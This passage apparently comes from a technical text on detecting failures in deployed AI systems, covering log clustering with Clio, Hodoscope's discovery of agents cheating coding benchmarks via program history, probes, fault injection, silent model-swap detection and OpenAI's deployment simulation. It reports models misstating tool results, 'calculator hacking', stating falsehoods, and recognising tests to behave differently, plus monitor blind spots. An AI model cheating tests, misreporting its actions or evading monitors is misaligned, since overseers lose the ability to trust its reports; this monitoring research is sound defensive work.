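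Keeping only the dimensions of a small image classifier's embedding that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best dimensions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. An operator would therefore need to know which kinds of unfamiliar input to expect before tuning the score. General-purpose text embeddings may preserve more detail than the classifier's. However, even a score that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly does not measure failure, because a system can handle an unfamiliar request well and a common one badly.

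### Clustering the log

A single strange conversation is hard to interpret, but 100 similar ones are much easier to notice and describe. Anthropic built an early system for finding such groups in chatbot logs, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in stages:

1. A language model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
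2. The software embeds one of these descriptions and groups similar ones with k-means, a method that assigns each case to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle.
3. A model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The software arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts browse on a map. They can colour the map by size, growth or the scores of safety classifiers.

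Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented transcripts whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so covering all the traffic in the running example would cost about $490 a day.

Clustering can reveal abuse that no grader would find by reading one conversation at a time. Anthropic's Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated and removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio when it launched a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections, because staff expected problems they could not list in advance.

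Operators can also use clusters to check existing monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Where they disagreed, staff found that the classifiers flagged clusters of harmless conversations, including job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison uses the model's score as the truth, so it can't reveal a type of harm that both the model and the classifiers overlook.

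The Clio paper says that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Part of the reason is that most clusters describe topics. If all 100 daily failures in the running example were among 5,000 questions about refunds, they would make up 2% of that cluster, and its summary would probably mention only refunds. An operator might do better by clustering on a different attribute, such as what the user objected to. If complaints about deleted files rose from 20 a day to 120, their cluster would grow sixfold, while their share of all traffic would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

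Privacy protections can remove clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 chats as an example of this minimum. A sample of 100,000 conversations from the running example would contain about ten failures, too few to form their own cluster under that limit. Anthropic's safety investigations don't apply this minimum, and they restrict the results to a small number of authorised staff.

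Anthropic still uses the system and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to its original announcement, *Clio* (2024). gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that the company used it for a February 2026 study of how much freedom people give their agents. The *Clio* entry in an online guide to the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, lists further uses, including a test of which tasks the model prefers, where clusters of real usage informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks. Neither the study nor the test was mainly a search for failures.

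Other recent tools help investigators who already have a suspicion. Docent (2025) turns a question about agents' behaviour into a written definition and counts matching transcripts. Inspect Scout (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, scans transcripts for problems specified in advance, such as a misconfigured test environment.

### Comparing groups of agent runs

Hodoscope, a tool that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026, highlights actions that are more common in one group of agent runs than in others. The groups might be different models doing the same tasks, or one model under different conditions. The tool's designers reasoned that a new way of cheating usually appears in some models or tasks but not others.

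The software splits each run into single actions, and a language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out file names and other details, so that two agents searching different programs for a function end up close together. The software embeds the summaries, places them on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of it. For group g, the difference at point p is

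Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (average of f at p over the other groups),

where f is the estimated density. Reviewers see a map with the group's distinctive areas in red and click on points to read the original actions.

Reviewers who prefer a list can use a ranking instead. The software multiplies each action's weight, which is based on Δ, by its distance from the nearest action already chosen, then picks the action with the highest product. This favours distinctive actions without showing the same one repeatedly.

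Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three testbeds with over 63,000 actions. In one of them, Commit0, agents rewrite code that has been removed from a program. The map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, often consulted the program's history, where the missing code was still available. Nobody had reported this flaw. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

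The other two testbeds contained known problems. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. The target group was GPT-5 on these tasks, and the comparison group was GPT-5 on the original tasks. On SWE-bench, the target group was iQuest-Coder-V1, which had used the git log trick, and the comparison group was four other models. The last two columns give the average number of the target group's actions a reviewer reads, up to and including the first clear case of cheating.

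| Testbed | Cheating actions in the target group | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 163 of 940 (17.3%) | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 297 of 26,375 (1.1%) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 132 of 4,006 (3.3%) | 3 | 29 |

The paper's main result, a 6-fold to 23-fold reduction in review effort, comes from these figures. They count only actions in the group already known to contain the cheating. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect would have to check the top of several lists, although random reading would also take longer.

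The evidence that comparing groups helps comes mostly from ImpossibleBench. When the researchers ignored the other groups and ranked actions only by how common they were within the target group, the first case of cheating appeared at position 62 on ImpossibleBench, but still at positions 1 and 4 on the other two datasets. Summarizing actions before embedding them helped most on SWE-bench, where embedding the raw actions moved the first case from position 3 to 31. Cheaper language models worked about as well as the default ones.

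An outlier detector did much worse. It looked for actions in the target group that did not fit the other groups' clusters. On SWE-bench, it reached the first case at position 87, later than random reading, even though the researchers had tuned it with the right answers. The cheating formed a dense cluster of its own, and the detector could not distinguish a repeated pattern from a one-off oddity.

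An operator who uses Hodoscope on live traffic needs a suitable comparison group, such as the previous version of the assistant. A failure that is equally common in both versions will not stand out. If the two groups receive different kinds of request, the map will partly show differences between users. A very rare failure may not form a visible cluster. In the running example, staff reading at random would have to read about 10,000 conversations on average to find the first failure. A 23-fold reduction would cut this to about 430, less than a day's work, but the reduction would probably be smaller because this failure is about 100 times rarer than the cheating in ImpossibleBench.

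Once a person has confirmed a new failure, the operator can add it to a grader's instructions, but this can make the grader worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to their graders' prompt, which raised GPT-4.1's AUC from 0.68 to 0.71. With the same examples, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of the cheating at a 5% false positive rate, down from 86%. They suggest that the examples may have drawn the stronger model's attention away from other forms of cheating.

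### From one confirmed failure to a labelled set

A definition written from a few examples can easily be too broad. To prevent this, *ProbeLLM* (2026) gives the model writing the definition some borderline failures, each paired with the most similar case that the tested system got right. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a definition only if it covers every failure in the group and excludes the nearest failures outside it. Both methods work on tests where software can verify the answers, but in a live log, staff have to confirm the cases themselves.

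Staff can then use similarity search to find more examples. They retrieve the logged cases whose embeddings are closest to the confirmed failure, label them, and train a simple classifier on the labels. Next, they label either the candidates with the least certain predictions or those with the highest predicted chance of failure. They add the neighbours of each newly labelled case to the pool of candidates and repeat the cycle until the label budget runs out.

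*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) measured how well this works for rare objects in photographs. The researchers started each search with 5 examples of the object and 95 other images, then labelled images in batches of 100 up to a total of 2,000.

| Data | Share of images with the object | Objects found, choosing unsure cases | Objects found, choosing likely cases |
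|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 450 objects | 0.114–0.203% | 57% | 74% |
| OpenImages, 153 objects | 0.002–0.088% | 35% | 35% |

Choosing likely cases found more examples on ImageNet than the other strategy, but the two produced almost equally good classifiers. Searching only among neighbours found nearly as many examples as scanning every image, but considered less than 7% of the images in ImageNet and less than 1% of those in OpenImages. This makes the method practical for very large logs. With 10 billion images, one machine could choose each batch in seconds.

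If an operator matched the OpenImages results, one day's 2,000 labels would find about 35 of the 100 failures in the running example. That estimate is probably too high for many failures, because photographs of monster trucks resemble one another, while the nearest neighbours of a wrong refund answer are mostly correct refund answers. Labelling those correct answers still helps train the classifier to distinguish them from wrong ones.

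A set collected this way can train a monitor, but its failure rate is not an estimate of prevalence. With 35 failures among 2,000 labels, the set's failure rate is 1.75%, which is 175 times the true rate. Weights cannot correct this, because the search gives most cases no chance of being selected. To estimate prevalence, the operator can draw a new weighted sample, using the finished classifier as the risk score.

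The set can also miss failures that differ from its first example. Suppose 60 of the 100 daily failures arise in typed questions and 40 in questions about uploaded photographs, and the first confirmed failure was typed. The search spreads through the typed cases and may never reach the photograph cases. A classifier trained on the result might catch 57 of the 60 typed failures and none of the 40 photograph failures. Its recall would be 95% on cases from its own set but 57% in live use. Choosing cases the classifier is unsure about doesn't help if it confidently treats the photograph cases as sound.

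Coleman and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Their method did much better on objects whose images formed one tight cluster, such as blackberries, than on scattered concepts such as "meal". An operator can reduce the problem by starting from several examples found in different ways, such as one from a user's complaint, one from a cluster and one from a random sample.

### How many kinds of failure remain?

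After finding several kinds of failure, an operator may want to know how likely the next case is to show a new one. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance, published in 1953 and often applied to animal species, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases examined. If staff read 2,000 random conversations and find 12 kinds of failure that each appear once, the estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. In the running example, that would mean about 6,000 conversations a day with a kind of failure that staff haven't seen.

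An operator who keeps checking the estimated chance of a new kind of failure, and stops when it looks low enough, will tend to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the operator checks. It uses the same kind of betting score as the sequential tests for drift. The paper tests the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model's descriptions of the failures formed 538 clusters. In resamples of these sessions, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

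The result depends on how finely the operator divides failures into kinds, and it gives a trivial new failure the same weight as a disastrous one. It also requires a random sample of the expected traffic, or a sample in which each case's chance of selection is known, so operators can't count cases found through anomaly scores or similarity search. For very rare failures, it needs at least as many labels as the rule of three requires.

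## What can test inputs sent to a live system reveal?

A probe is a test input for which the operator already knows the right response, or some property of it, and which the operator sends to the live system. The methods described so far can detect a failure only after a user has encountered it and the log has recorded it. Probes can let the operator find the failure first. Software can often check the response, so probing uses little of the label budget. However, probes only measure how the system responds to probes, and it may respond differently to users.

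### Questions with known answers

The simplest test inputs are a fixed list of questions. Software sends them on a schedule and compares each reply with an answer key. This can catch a system giving an outdated refund deadline even when the logs show no sign of the error, as long as staff update the answer key when the policy changes.

A short list of test questions is enough to detect a large decline. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of three resellers. Fifty questions would expose a gap that size, since chance typically moves either score by only 5 to 7 points. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 84% to 82%, with a 5% false alarm rate, an operator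 would need about 5,500 new questions in each of two runs. Asking the same questions both times would reduce that number.

Broad question lists also cost money to run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, an amount a company could easily afford but a volunteer might not.

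### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a fault hits a fraction f of requests at random, and the operator wants a 95% chance that at least one of n independent probes meets it. As in the rule of three, (1 − f)^n must then be 5% or less, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

For f = 1%, n is 299, and for any small f it is close to 3/f. The failure in the running example, at 0.01%, would take 29,956 probes, which would add 3% to the day's traffic. Far fewer are needed if the probes target the kind of conversation where the failure is concentrated. If 80 of the 100 daily failures occur in the 10,000 Portuguese conversations, 373 realistic Portuguese probes are enough.

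The f in the formula is the fault's rate among probes, which can be very different from its rate among users. Suppose the assistant fails whenever a user attaches a document of more than 200 pages, and such requests make up 1% of traffic. If every probe is a short question, f is zero, and even 299,000 probes will not trigger the fault.

Probes can also miss a fault that affects only some servers. Suppose one of 100 servers has the wrong settings. If each probe goes to a random server, 299 probes have about a 95% chance of reaching the faulty one. But if the service sends every request from one account to the same server, 299 probes from that account all test one server, and the chance that it is the faulty one is still 1%. An operator who can send probes to specific servers is certain to reach the faulty one with 100 probes, one per server.

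A probe can also trigger a fault without revealing it. If the answer check flags only half of the faulty replies, detecting a 1% fault takes 598 probes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs that degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula, 18 random probes at the peak would very probably have encountered them, but a degraded reply can still look plausible. The paper also cites the episode as an example of routing errors, which send requests to misconfigured servers that probes may never reach.

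### Comparing two outputs

Many requests have no known correct answer to compare the output with. Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs. For example, an assistant should give the same refund deadline when software rephrases the question, and a lending model should give the same score when only the applicant's name changes.

If a test question with only one right answer is sent twice and the two replies disagree, at least one is wrong. So if the replies disagree in 20% of pairs, at least 10% of all replies are wrong. The true share may be much higher, because this test misses cases where the assistant gives the same wrong answer both times.

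A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so the operator should send some questions twice without changing them. If the answers disagree for 4% of unchanged pairs and 10% of rephrased pairs, rephrasing accounts for only about 6 percentage points. The other 4 points are also failures, but they come from run-to-run variation.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran 561,267 such tests on three language models, so the method works at scale. Its coverage depends on the relations people have thought of and programmed. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), the tool behind those tests implements 36 of the 191 relations that its developers collected. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also covers uses in dialogue, document retrieval and agents. Where privacy rules allow, operators of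 live systems can base tests on recent user questions so that the tests stay close to real traffic.

### Injected faults

Some failures happen only when something around the AI system breaks, for example when a database stops responding. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a paper on groups of cooperating agents, points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Testers therefore cause them deliberately. Teams that build conventional software call this chaos engineering when they do it in production. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents and traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that made parts of Netflix's own service fail.

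To test an agent, software placed between the agent and its tools alters what the tools return. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve types of fault, ten times each. On average, the agents passed 9.2 of the ten tests both when a tool failed to run properly and when the fault concerned security, but only 4.8 when the tool returned bad data. The gap makes sense because a tool that crashes usually produces an error message, while a wrong price looks like any other price. Bad data would go unnoticed in ordinary logs for the same reason.

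The tester decides how often each fault occurs, so these pass rates don't show how often the live system fails. If one live conversation in 5,000 involves bad data and the agent mishandles half of those cases, the failure rate is one in 10,000. The operator needs another source for the one-in-5,000 figure. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools. But people report some faults more readily than others, so the paper recommends using the mix to stress-test agents, not to certify them.

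### Trying a new version on live traffic

In a shadow release, a new version of the system receives copies of live requests, and the software stores its replies without showing them to users. Both versions handle the same requests, so staff can concentrate on the cases where they differ. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of this,

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g is the type of outcome a version chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. Suppose an update turns five answers into refusals and five refusals into answers among 100 requests. The refusal rate stays the same, but D is 10%, and staff have ten requests to read. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses a change from a right answer to a wrong one, because both count as answering, so *RADE* says to score correctness separately.

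Shadow releases become unrealistic after the first reply, because the user sees only the old version's reply and responds to that. Agents are even harder to test this way because they take actions. If the software blocks the new version's actions, the new version won't have their results in its later steps. If the software allows them, both versions may carry out the same action, such as sending an email, so that it happens twice.

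A canary release avoids this by letting the new version serve a small share of real users. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, suggests starting with 5–10% of requests. Suppose a new version raises the assistant's failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%. With 5% of the traffic, it causes 50 failures a day instead of the 1,000 a full release would cause. Staff can label 3,000 of its conversations in a day and a half and can expect to find three failures. If they raise an alarm at two or more, they will catch the bad version about 80% of the time and wrongly stop a version no worse than the old one about 4% of the time. The operator should choose the canary users at random, since volunteers or users in one country may send different requests from everyone else.

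### Silent changes in hosted models

Many companies rent a language model from a provider and can't see when it changes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) that a service can still pass its uptime and speed checks after a change to the model, the software that runs it or the hardware. A customer can check for such changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the distribution of replies with a reference sample, taken earlier from the same service or from a trusted copy of the model.

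In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a two-sample test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to check whether two models give the same distribution of replies. They sent 25 prompts ten times each and measured the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where their text matched. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave a different distribution of replies from the weights Meta had published.

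*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later tried the test on quantised versions of smaller models. The test detected them less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. Differences in the software running a model could also produce a large MMD even when the model was the same.

Other methods published in 2025 use the probabilities behind the text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and uses these probabilities to choose one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the service's replies with a trusted copy of the model that the customer runs. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test finds where the service's choice ranks under the copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The method can't check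 a model whose weights the provider keeps secret.

The 2025 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs no copy, but the service has to return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. The customer sends the letter "x", asks for a single token and checks whether the average log-probabilities have changed. The table compares this method with two alternatives on models that the researchers altered slightly. The AUC measures how well each test separates altered models from unaltered ones.

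| Method | Requests per test | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions with known answers | 1,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 250 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The researchers also sent the letter hourly to 189 live services, for periods within a span of more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't verify the changes. Two of the providers they asked said they could not share details, and two others didn't reply.

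Chauvin and colleagues (2026) use "border inputs" to detect model changes in services that return only text. At the minimum randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input, two tokens are so nearly tied that the first token still varies. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two replies disappears. The customer sends five border inputs three times each. If a two-way tie still holds, three replies to one input agree by chance 25% of the time, but this happens for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 tests. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in eight of 53 live services. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

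Leshin and colleagues' monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies using a measure closely related to the MMD. When the researchers changed a test model themselves, the monitor usually raised an alarm at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a small reduction in the model's randomness. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. Another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm at nearly every check in November, so a customer would have learned little from any single alarm.

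The newest method asks a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models tend to have favourites, which differ from one model to another. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, send five such questions 50 times each, test each question separately and combine the five p-values:

T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p)), combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

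If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, so the four uninformative questions don't hide the strong result. For the four models studied most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

Harmless changes also trigger this test. Asking DeepSeek Flash to reply in lower case or in a fixed format made it fail the test at least 99% of the time, although the model was the same. Like drift tests, all of these methods detect only differences, so customers can use them as a cheap first check and, if one raises an alarm, ask the system questions with known answers. A clean result can also go out of date because the service may switch models the next day, as Zhang and colleagues warn about the resellers.

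### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airports have inserted test cases into live work for decades. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced it. The software could also show a bag that didn't exist, and it recorded each screener's responses for officials to review. Airports still typically use threat image projection to measure screeners' performance, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

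The main measure is the hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener reports. Measuring it reliably for one person takes about 100 projections, and even then, a screener who finds 90 of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%. The hit rate also depends on the pictures, because screeners find threats harder to spot at an awkward angle or behind other objects. In one small experiment, it also varied with the software that blended the threat into the bag. If the pictures are too easy, the hit rate will overstate the share of real weapons the screener would find.

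Projection also affects how screeners perform. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report one, and they miss more as a result. Projected threats appear regularly, and a message immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. This probably keeps them more alert, so the hit rate applies to screeners who are used to being tested. Staff who read AI logs have the same problem with rarity, since they would see one failure every five days in the running example. Adding known failures to the logs they read could keep them in practice as well as measure their recall. Probes don't change a deployed model in this way unless the operator trains it on them.

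The message also shows a screener who raises an alarm whether the threat was fictional, so nobody searches a passenger for a gun that doesn't exist.

### Side effects and recognisable tests

Probes of AI agents need a similar safeguard, because an agent that receives a test request to cancel an order may cancel a real one. Injected faults are riskier. If the testing software hides the confirmation of a successful payment, the agent may pay again. The operator wants to find this kind of failure without spending a customer's money. Test accounts prevent most of this harm, but they may use different servers or permissions from customers' accounts, so tests on them may miss some faults.

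Probes also contaminate the log. Suppose an operator adds 30,000 difficult probes a day to the running example, and the assistant fails on 1% of them. The log now contains 400 failures instead of 100, and a failure rate estimated from a random sample of the whole log would be nearly four times the true rate. The operator has to label every probe as a test and exclude it from estimates and training data. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that records each injected fault and its type alongside the affected step. The operator also has to keep the label out of the text the model reads, because the model could treat a labeled probe differently.

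Fixed questions become less useful over time because they can end up in a model's training data, or developers may adjust the system until it passes them. If the assistant scores 95% on the old list and 88% on new questions of the same difficulty, the old list now overstates its performance. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set, to compare results over time, and a fresh set, to check whether those comparisons are still valid.

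A dishonest provider could also recognise the probes and send only those to the advertised model. The cheapest tests are the easiest to recognise, since few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask for a favourite colour 50 times. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid such patterns. Providers can also block probes, perhaps unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through one marketplace for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which stopped the single-token test there.

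Language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Test inputs built from real user messages and sent at ordinary times are harder to recognise. The operator can also label the failures in a sample of similar live conversations and compare the failure rates. If the system fails much less often on the test inputs, the test results are too optimistic.

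## Can replaying past conversations reveal how a new model will fail?

An operator that keeps its logs can test a new model on conversations its users have already had. The operator takes the opening of each conversation, lets the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. This resembles a shadow release, but it uses old conversations, so it can run before the new model is connected to the live system. OpenAI's results suggest that the method usefully forecasts failures that are fairly common in chat, but it has been less reliable for failures that involve tools.

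### The steps of a deployment simulation

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI had tried this on its GPT-5 models. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has six steps:

1. Staff draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
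2. The new model, called the candidate, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure that are not yet on the operator's list, and staff add any that matter.
4. Staff freeze a grader prompt for each kind of failure, so that nobody can adjust the definition later to fit the results.
5. AI graders label the replies. The share they flag is the forecast of the failure rate.
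6. After release, the same graders label live conversations with the new model, and staff compare the two rates.

Suppose the operator in the running example replays 200,000 openings with a new version of its assistant. If the new version fails as often as the old one, it should produce about 20 failures, though the number would typically vary by four or five due to chance. If it fails ten times as often, it should produce about 200 failures, and no user will have seen any of them.

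Comparing the forecast with the later measurement tests the replay but not the graders, because the same graders produce both. A grader's false alarms would inflate the failure rate in both, so the forecast would still look accurate.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They used each successive model to replay conversation openings from its predecessor's traffic, which gave three sets of forecasts. Graders built on GPT-5 checked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task.

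The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI already used. The tests use real user messages that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the live rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of failure, the simulation correctly predicted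 the direction of 84% of the large changes.

The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on one rare failure. Three of the 13 changes involved extremist content, which no model produced in the Challenging Prompts tests. Those tests therefore predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. For the ten remaining changes, the simulation was right in nine and Challenging Prompts in seven. The live rates for extremist content are also uncertain, since GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 is about four cases in 200,000 conversations.

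Predicting a failure's rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of 1.5 times. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting double the true rate is as large an error as forecasting half of it.

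Even a crude forecast would achieve a high correlation, because some kinds of failure are over 100 times as common as others, which makes their order easy to get roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates will continue.

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

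| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
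| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the failure became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. An operator who had assumed no change would have missed the increase. But the simulation also predicted that false statements of fact would become much less common, and they became more common.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood per conversation,

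−[K · ln(p) + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K of the N live conversations contained the failure. A lower score is better, and errors on common failures tend to affect the average most. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but slightly worse on average. Its large gain on misstated tool results was nearly the same size as its loss on false statements of fact, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

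The simulation does better on the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its rate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's was for eight of these, but for only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in the first group. An operator also can't know beforehand which failures belong there. Still, operators most need to hear about large changes, and they can't predict any by assuming that rates stay the same.

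The simulation scored better than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts on six of nine kinds of content. The p-value was 0.047, but the researchers calculated it after seeing the outcomes and correcting two errors in their data. Both corrections counted against the simulation. The original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before release, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

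### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. A user could believe that an answer came from the web when the model had only done arithmetic. This failure appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied.

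Their audit would have found the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. The openings came from conversations with GPT-5, which did not behave this way, so searching the old logs would not have revealed it. The behaviour appeared when GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to the same openings, and the audit detected it. A replay can therefore expose a failure that has never occurred in the operator's logs, as long as ordinary requests are enough to trigger it.

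The researchers ran this audit after they knew about calculator hacking, and the failure was fairly common, so the audit is weak evidence that this method would find subtler ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, describes a more direct check on a related monitor for coding agents. Staff removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then had it rate serious cases from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of them at least 2 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half reached 3. Since people mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, they could have missed many serious failures of a new kind.

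The study's largest error for GPT-5.4 was its forecast of calculator hacking. The simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the live rate was 35.2. An operator who trusted the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live traffic. This separates two sources of error:

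- The openings may be out of date. Replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's openings and then on its own shows how much this matters, since everything else stays the same.
- The simulated environment may differ from the live one. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own openings and comparing the result with its live rate shows this error.

The two errors multiply. If outdated openings halve the predicted rate and a faulty environment halves it again, the forecast is a quarter of the true rate. With a perfect environment, the forecast for any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it. Tools that behaved unrealistically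 may also have contributed.

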